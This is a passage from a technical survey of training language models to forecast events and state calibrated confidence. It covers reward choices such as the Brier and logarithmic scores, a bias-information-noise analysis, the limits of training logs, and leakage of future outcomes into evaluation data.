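| Questions | Coverage, single and multiple | Accuracy, single and multiple | ECE, single and multiple | Brier score, single and multiple |
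|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.65, 0.77 | 55%, 43% | 0.02, 0.01 | 0.24, 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | 0.22, 0.27 | 17%, 19% | 0.13, 0.31 | 0.16, 0.22 |
| MBPP | 0.89, 1.38 | 27%, 48% | 0.53, 0.37 | 0.53, 0.38 |

On DDXPlus, the wider coverage lowered the accuracy of the top answer by 12 points. Confidence in the top answer did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones despite an ECE of 0.01, since a constant forecast at 43% accuracy would get a Brier score of about 0.245. On MBPP, part of the gain came from the prompt, since the untrained model already reached 37% when asked for three programs.

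Calibration got worse on HotpotQA because the model tended to give three confidences that added up to 100%. Fewer than 30% of its answer sets contained the right answer, so the total should usually have been far lower. Training didn't correct this, even though the reward penalized it. Puri and colleagues suggest this is because the model rarely produced any other total, much as other models rarely write low confidence values.

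### When fine-tuning corrects the spread

Some models vary their answers too much. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason before answering GSM8K problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often had only a modest lead. Suppose the right answer gets 60% of the samples on every problem. Raising its share to 100% would improve the Brier score to zero, whereas the same shift made the score much worse for the patients.

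Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that supervised fine-tuning can correct both too little and too much variation in a model's answers. They divided the probability that two of a model's responses match by the probability that two people's responses match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

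Four small instruction-tuned models were fine-tuned on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Smaller amounts of data sometimes moved a model further from the human level. The model that started closest to it rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey before recovering. On programming problems, variety was measured by how similar the programs were in structure. Two models started out too varied and two too uniform, and all four moved toward the human level.

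This fits the losses in Olmo 3. Supervised fine-tuning pulls a model toward the distribution of its training examples, so answers from thousands of people can widen its range, while examples from two teacher models can narrow it. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's and the population's matching probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions. A model that closely learns the population's distribution must therefore have about as much variety as the population.

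The reverse doesn't hold. If a checkpoint diagnosed A in 40% of samples and B in 60%, two of its samples would match 52% of the time, as often as two of the patients share a disease. Its ratio would be 1, but its Brier score would be 0.56 instead of 0.48 because it swaps the two diseases' frequencies.

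## Models trained to forecast real events

A model can't have memorized the outcomes of public events that happen after its training data ends. But a single outcome, unlike the answer to a mathematics problem, is a noisy test, because even an ideal forecast of 70% looks wrong three times in ten. Detecting a small error in a model's forecasts can therefore take hundreds of independent events.

Forecasts sometimes take months to resolve, so most developers train on events that have already resolved. They give the model only information from before a chosen date and base the reward on what happened after it.

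### Learning from a prediction market

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events. The prompts included news headlines from before the forecast date, and the reward was the negative Brier score. A later run added 100,000 questions generated by a language model. They trained on each question only once because the model memorized the outcomes on further passes.

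The researchers tested the result on 1,265 later questions:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Combining seven forecasts may explain part of the gain. The trained model was far less accurate than the market, but its forecasts seem to have contained some information that the prices did not reflect. In simulated bets on events that the market priced between 40% and 60%, the model won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When prices were closer to 0% or 100%, its bets did no better than chance.

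A version trained with standard GRPO put 39% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% for a version trained without dividing by the standard deviation. This difference fits Bereket and Leskovec's explanation. The paper doesn't report AUROC or recalibrated scores, so the lower Brier score could come from better calibration, better sorting or both.

### Five proper scores as rewards

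A follow-up experiment helps separate these. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with five different rewards and kept the questions, optimizer and number of steps the same. They built the questions with a method from *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). Each question comes from information available on a certain date, and a separate program settles it from later news. They used 7,076 questions for training and 965 for testing, of which 28.5% resolved YES. During training, the model made eight forecasts per question, and the optimizer was GRPO without the division or a KL penalty.

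All five rewards are strictly proper, but they differ in how much they penalize particular errors. The logarithmic score penalizes confident misses most. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast. Two scores from the "beta family" concentrate their penalties in one part of the probability scale, Beta(2,8) at low probabilities and Beta(8,8) near 50%.

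The table pools five forecasts for each test question:

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.1099 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.0568 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.0434 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.0538 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.0449 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.0954 | 0.737 |

Always forecasting the test set's base rate would score 0.204. Relative to that baseline, the untrained model's skill was about 9%, and training with the Brier reward raised it to 19%. A paired bootstrap gives a range of 0.012 to 0.031 for the fall in the Brier score, which is clearly too large to be luck if the questions are independent. The models trained with the Brier and logarithmic rewards had scores only 0.0005 apart, which is far too small a difference to matter.

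Beta(8,8) shows how a proper score can still train a model poorly. Less than 1% of its weight lies below 20% or above 80%, so a model that states 15% for an event with a 5% chance loses almost no score. Most events in the test didn't happen, so this probably explains much of the remaining calibration error. But the researchers used the same settings for every reward, and Beta(8,8) might have done better with different ones.

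### Bias, information and noise

To find out where the gains came from, Turtel and colleagues used a model developed for human forecasters in *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021). In this model, bias is a systematic tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the part of a forecaster's judgment that varies with the outcome, and noise is the part that varies independently of it.

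Satopää and colleagues illustrate the three with a game in which people forecast whether two tosses of a fair coin will both be heads. The table applies Murphy's decomposition to their examples. The base rate is 25%, so the uncertainty term is 0.188.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees neither toss | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
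| Sees the first toss, but thinks heads has a 60% chance | 0% or 60% | 0.005 | 0.063 | 0.130 |
| Sees only an unrelated toss and takes it for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.063 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Sees one real toss and one unrelated toss, and takes both as real | 0% or 100% | 0.083 | 0.021 | 0.250 |

Murphy's reliability term includes the errors of both the biased and the noisy forecasters. Noise can also lower resolution. The last forecaster has as much information as the second, because their forecasts have the same covariance with the outcomes, but its resolution is a third as high. Resolution measures how much information someone could recover from the finished forecasts, whereas the bias-information-noise model is meant to estimate how much the forecaster had before noise distorted it.

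For real events, the model assumes that each outcome depends on a hidden variable Z\*, which has a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and that the event happens if Z\* is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect reading of this variable, Z. Then

bias μ = mean of Z − mean of Z\*,

information γ = covariance of Z and Z\*,

noise δ = variance of Z − γ.

The forecaster does not know about the bias and noise, so it states the probability Φ(Z/√(1 − γ)), where Φ converts a point on the standard normal curve into a probability. Statistical software estimates the three quantities from many forecasts and outcomes.

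The method divides an improvement among the three quantities by changing them one at a time from their values before training to their values after, and calculating the expected Brier score at each step. The effect of each change depends on which changes came before it, so the method averages each effect over all six possible orders.

### Where the improvement came from

The table gives each contribution as a percentage of the Brier score that the fitted model assigns to untrained GPT-OSS-120B. Positive values are improvements.

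| Reward | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 5.75 | 3.70 | 0.44 |
| Logarithmic | 6.06 | 1.29 | 2.60 |
| Spherical | 6.35 | 2.16 | −0.38 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.63 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.73 | 3.68 | −1.57 |

Lower bias contributed most to the improvement for all five rewards, though only barely for Beta(8,8). For that reward, information contributed most when the researchers took the median of the five forecasts for each question instead of pooling them. The three contributions for the Brier reward add up to 9.9%, compared with an observed improvement of 11.4%, because the fitted model only approximates the data.

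The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Much of what they learned may therefore be that questions of this kind usually resolve NO. A simple recalibration could have made the same correction. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing reinforcement learning with a separate calibrator given the same data and computing budget. It cites an experiment in which such a calibrator did better than fine-tuning a model to forecast.

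Satopää and colleagues had found a different pattern in people. Using a four-year forecasting tournament on world politics, they estimated how training in probability, working in teams and selecting top performers improved forecasts. In each case, the largest part of the improvement came from less noise.

The estimated rise in information is weaker evidence of new knowledge than it may seem, because exaggerating forecasts also raises the estimate. Suppose a calibrated forecaster has information of 0.20 and no noise, and half of all events happen. The forecaster then starts to exaggerate, stating 69% instead of 60% and 95% instead of 80%. The ranking of the questions stays the same, but solving the equations above for the new forecasts gives information of 0.36 and noise of 0.28. The information left after the forecaster corrects for noise, which Satopää and colleagues show is γ²/(γ + δ),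 stays at 0.20. If the calibrated forecaster had instead hedged by moving every forecast toward 50%, the equations would require negative noise, which the model doesn't allow.

AUROC is a useful check because exaggeration alone doesn't change it. With the Brier reward, it rose from 0.725 to 0.751. It also rose, from 0.742 to 0.771, when the researchers used the median of five forecasts, so the gain didn't come only from samples varying less. Each AUROC has a standard error of nearly 0.02 on 965 questions, although the error of a paired difference would be smaller. The model probably learned to sort the questions somewhat better.

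Turtel and colleagues also trained three versions each with the Brier and logarithmic rewards, using different random seeds:

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC in each run | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1662 | 0.0655 | 0.733, 0.733, 0.752 | 0.7395 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1651 | 0.0426 | 0.743, 0.740, 0.735 | 0.7395 |

The Brier reward no longer led in AUROC, and the logarithmic reward had the slightly better Brier score. Both average AUROCs were still above the untrained model's 0.725. The bias-information-noise model still showed a clear difference between the rewards. Compared with the logarithmic reward, the Brier reward gained 2.46% from information but lost 2.28% from noise and 1.19% from bias.

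The forecasts of the models trained with the Brier reward had more information and more noise than those of the models trained with the other reward, but the same AUROC. Turtel and colleagues treat this as a robust difference in the kinds of errors the two rewards produce. But exaggeration also produces this pattern, and the models trained with the Brier reward had the larger calibration error. Part of their apparent advantage in information may just be more extreme forecasts.

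The estimates also assume that the hidden variables are normally distributed, that forecasters within a group are interchangeable, and that the events are independent. Satopää and colleagues found in simulations that moderate violations of these assumptions had little effect on the estimates. In their data from human forecasters, forecasts for different events had a median correlation of just 0.13. Questions generated from the news might be more closely related, since several can come from one story.

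### Reading a training log

A developer's published log often includes only an average reward. One example is Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a recipe for users of the company's training service, Tinker. It trains Qwen3.8-27B on 1,024 prediction-market questions and tests it every 16 steps on 256 questions about later events. The reward is 1 minus the Brier score, or zero if the reply has no readable probability.

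| Step | 0 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 | 80 | 96 | 112 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.7998 | 0.8166 | 0.8207 | 0.8222 | 0.8262 | 0.8202 | 0.8071 | 0.8288 | 0.8294 |

For comparison, always answering 50% earns 0.7500, and always answering the training questions' base rate earns 0.7709. The model beat both before training, so its forecasts were already somewhat useful. During training, its Brier score fell from 0.2002 to 0.1706 (lower is better).

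About 5% of the improvement came from fixing the 0.2% of replies that were unreadable at step 0, not from better forecasting. In a second run with another model, GLM-5.3, 1.4% of replies were unreadable at first, and fixing them accounts for about a fifth of the rise from 0.7952 to 0.8475.

The scores in the log make it very unlikely that the model gave every question the same forecast. The log doesn't include the base rate of the test questions, but if NO was the more common outcome, a constant forecast could score 0.8294 only if fewer than 22% of them resolved YES. Forecasting the training base rate for each of those questions scored just 0.7709, so the training base rate would then have to be above 46%. The base rates of the two sets are unlikely to differ that much.

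The log does not show whether the model learned to sort the questions better. Better calibration could explain the entire 0.028 gain among readable replies if the reliability term started at 0.028 or more. That would mean a typical gap of about 17 percentage points between forecasts and observed frequencies, which is large but possible for an untrained forecaster.

Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 75.3%, but this doesn't show that the model got better at ranking events by likelihood. If a model lowers every forecast by 10 percentage points, forecasts that were between 50% and 60% become predictions of NO. Accuracy then rises if most of those events didn't happen, even though the ranking hasn't changed.

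The log also has no confidence intervals. If the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, the standard error of the average change is about 0.009. The total gain of 0.030 would then be convincing, but most differences between neighboring checkpoints would not. The true uncertainty is probably larger because some questions concern the same event. One match, for example, had separate questions about a win for Paris Saint-Germain, a win for Real Madrid and a tie.

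A few more numbers would settle most of this:

| Extra measurement | What it would help decide |
|---|---|
| Base rate of the test questions | Whether a constant forecast could earn as much |
| AUROC at each checkpoint | Whether the model ranks the questions better |
| Brier score after recalibration on separate questions | How much of the gain requires more than recalibration |
| Paired intervals that resample whole events | Whether the differences exceed chance |

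The evaluator could calculate all four measurements from the saved forecasts and outcomes, without running the model again.

### Questions without a fixed list of answers

Yes-or-no questions are flawed training data because poor reasoning often gives the right answer. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) mainly used open questions instead, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. One language model wrote questions from about 248,000 news articles, and another checked and edited them, leaving about 52,000. The researchers trained OpenForecaster, an 8-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3-8B, on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions.

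With the RLCR reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Under RLCR, a guess with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, earns only 0.0025 on average. Adding a second point for a right answer raises this to 0.0525, and stating the true probability still maximizes the expected reward. With the added point, "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples and accuracy improved. The combined score for correctness and confidence on the validation questions was at least as good as with RLCR.

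Chandak and colleagues give an example in which the model "learns to hedge". Asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff, it answered South Korea with 85% confidence before training and 60% after 400 steps. The correct answer was India, so the lower confidence scored better. But one question isn't enough to tell whether the model was hedging in the sense used here or correcting its overconfidence.

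### Better forecasts through training and research

Reinforcement learning can also improve a forecasting system that already searches for evidence. In Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic describes training GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions with the Brier reward. Other models first researched each question, and GPT-OSS-120B then gave a probability distribution over when the event might happen.

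The test used a logarithmic score that gives 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. On questions from a tournament in the second quarter of 2025, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models in the comparison. Always forecasting 18.8%, the share of similar questions that resolved YES in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3.

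Training added 7 points when the model had the research and the forecasting tools, but only 3 when it didn't. Without them, the trained model never matched an untrained model that had them, so the information in the prompt and the way the model used it mattered more than the training. Mantic doesn't separate calibration from discrimination. Its best combination of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one from each of three other models, which suggests that the trained model's errors differed from theirs.

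### When single outcomes make calibration worse

But rewarding a model with real outcomes can make its calibration worse. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) found this in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, when they trained models to estimate each team's chance of winning during American football games. They blame the noise in single outcomes, and argue that the training updates also corrupted the model's written reasoning.

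Their remedy replaces the result with the share of past teams that won from a similar position. Suppose that share is 70%. Scored against actual results, a forecast of 80% does 0.05 better than a forecast of 70% if the team wins and 0.15 worse if it loses, which averages 0.01 worse. Scored against the share, the 80% forecast always does 0.01 worse, so the average incentive is the same but without the noise from individual results.

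They also prevented the updates from changing the reasoning, either by having the model answer directly or by applying the updates only to the forecast. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way was as well calibrated as the betting market. The model's Brier score was the same as a simple table of past results achieved, so the gain doesn't show that the model found information the table lacked.

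The results for GPT-OSS-120B show that training on single outcomes can improve calibration under other conditions. Football may be a harder case because all the moments in a game share one result, so thousands of training examples may contain only a few hundred independent outcomes. But the remedy is possible in football because there are enough close precedents to provide a reliable rate, which is true of few elections or peace talks.

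### How future information leaks in

All of these experiments ask models to forecast events whose outcomes the developers already know, so information about the outcomes can leak to the model. Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through a model's parameters, when its training data include the outcomes, from leakage through the information it receives with the question.

The first kind is hard to exclude if the developer hasn't published a reliable cutoff date. For Qwen3.8, Thinking Machines relies on reports that the model's own outputs put its cutoff in early 2025. Comparing checkpoints of the same model doesn't remove the problem. Both may have memorized an outcome, but perhaps only the later one has learned to use it in a forecast. Its improvement would then look like better forecasting.

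News searches cause the second kind. Publishers update articles without changing the original date, and search engines may rank pages by what later became important. Chandak and colleagues therefore used fixed monthly copies of the news and gave the model only articles published at least a month before a question resolved. In the 2025 experiment, Turtel and colleagues had another model check for headlines that revealed later events, and excluded questions with such headlines from the test.

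The choice of questions can also reveal outcomes. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by December, and a researcher collects the resolved ones in June. If ten of the events have happened by then, the collection contains only those ten questions, all resolved YES, even if most of the 100 eventually resolve NO. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed.

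Questions written from news reports of the outcome can also give away the answer. More than 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues' program first selected contained the answer. When they trained a model without removing these leaks, the model got worse at forecasting, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. Subtler hints can remain after editing, as when a question about which country will face a new tariff implies that some country will.

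Mantic's experiment has a different weakness. Its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, so the test period falls inside the training period. A training prompt from the autumn could mention the winner of an election that the model later has to forecast as if it were still spring. The safest test uses questions still open when the model makes its forecasts, but the evaluator then has to wait for the results.

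### Changing base rates and new subjects

Even without leakage, improvements may not carry over to other questions. In the experiment with five rewards, 27.0% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions resolved YES, so learning that most questions resolve NO would have helped a model on the test.

Suppose the same model is tested on a set in which half of the questions resolve YES, and the evidence for each outcome is otherwise as strong as before. By Bayes' rule, events it gives a 30% chance would now happen about 52% of the time. On those questions, this error adds about 0.05 to the Brier score, more than twice the entire improvement from training. AUROC would stay the same, and a new recalibration map could correct the probabilities.

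Real base rates change between question sets. Mantic's constant forecast of 18.8% scored 22.3, which implies that about 23% of the test questions resolved YES. This change is small, and knowing the right rate would have added less than a point to the score. Base rates could differ much more between sets of questions written by a language model, because the share that resolve YES depends partly on how the model phrases them. An evaluator should therefore report base rates and scores separately for each source of questions.

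The form of the training questions also matters. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open questions, 20,000 yes-or-no questions, or an equal mixture of the two. Training on open questions raised accuracy on other open questions from 19.3% to 22.4% but didn't help with yes-or-no questions. Training on yes-or-no questions alone hardly improved the score on open ones. The mixture gave the best balance of performance across both kinds.

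Improvements also varied by subject. On questions from one newspaper, OpenForecaster's accuracy rose from 22% to 33% for world news but stayed at 43% for sport. Each group had fewer than 40 questions, so these figures are rough.

Calibration seems to transfer more easily than skill at particular subjects. After training on news, OpenForecaster was also better calibrated on SimpleQA's obscure facts and on two sets of difficult exam questions. Its forecasts for events as late as 2028 became more consistent, with 44% smaller violations on one measure of whether related probabilities fit together. For example, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%. Checks like this don't require outcomes, but a model could pass the 100% check by always answering 50%.
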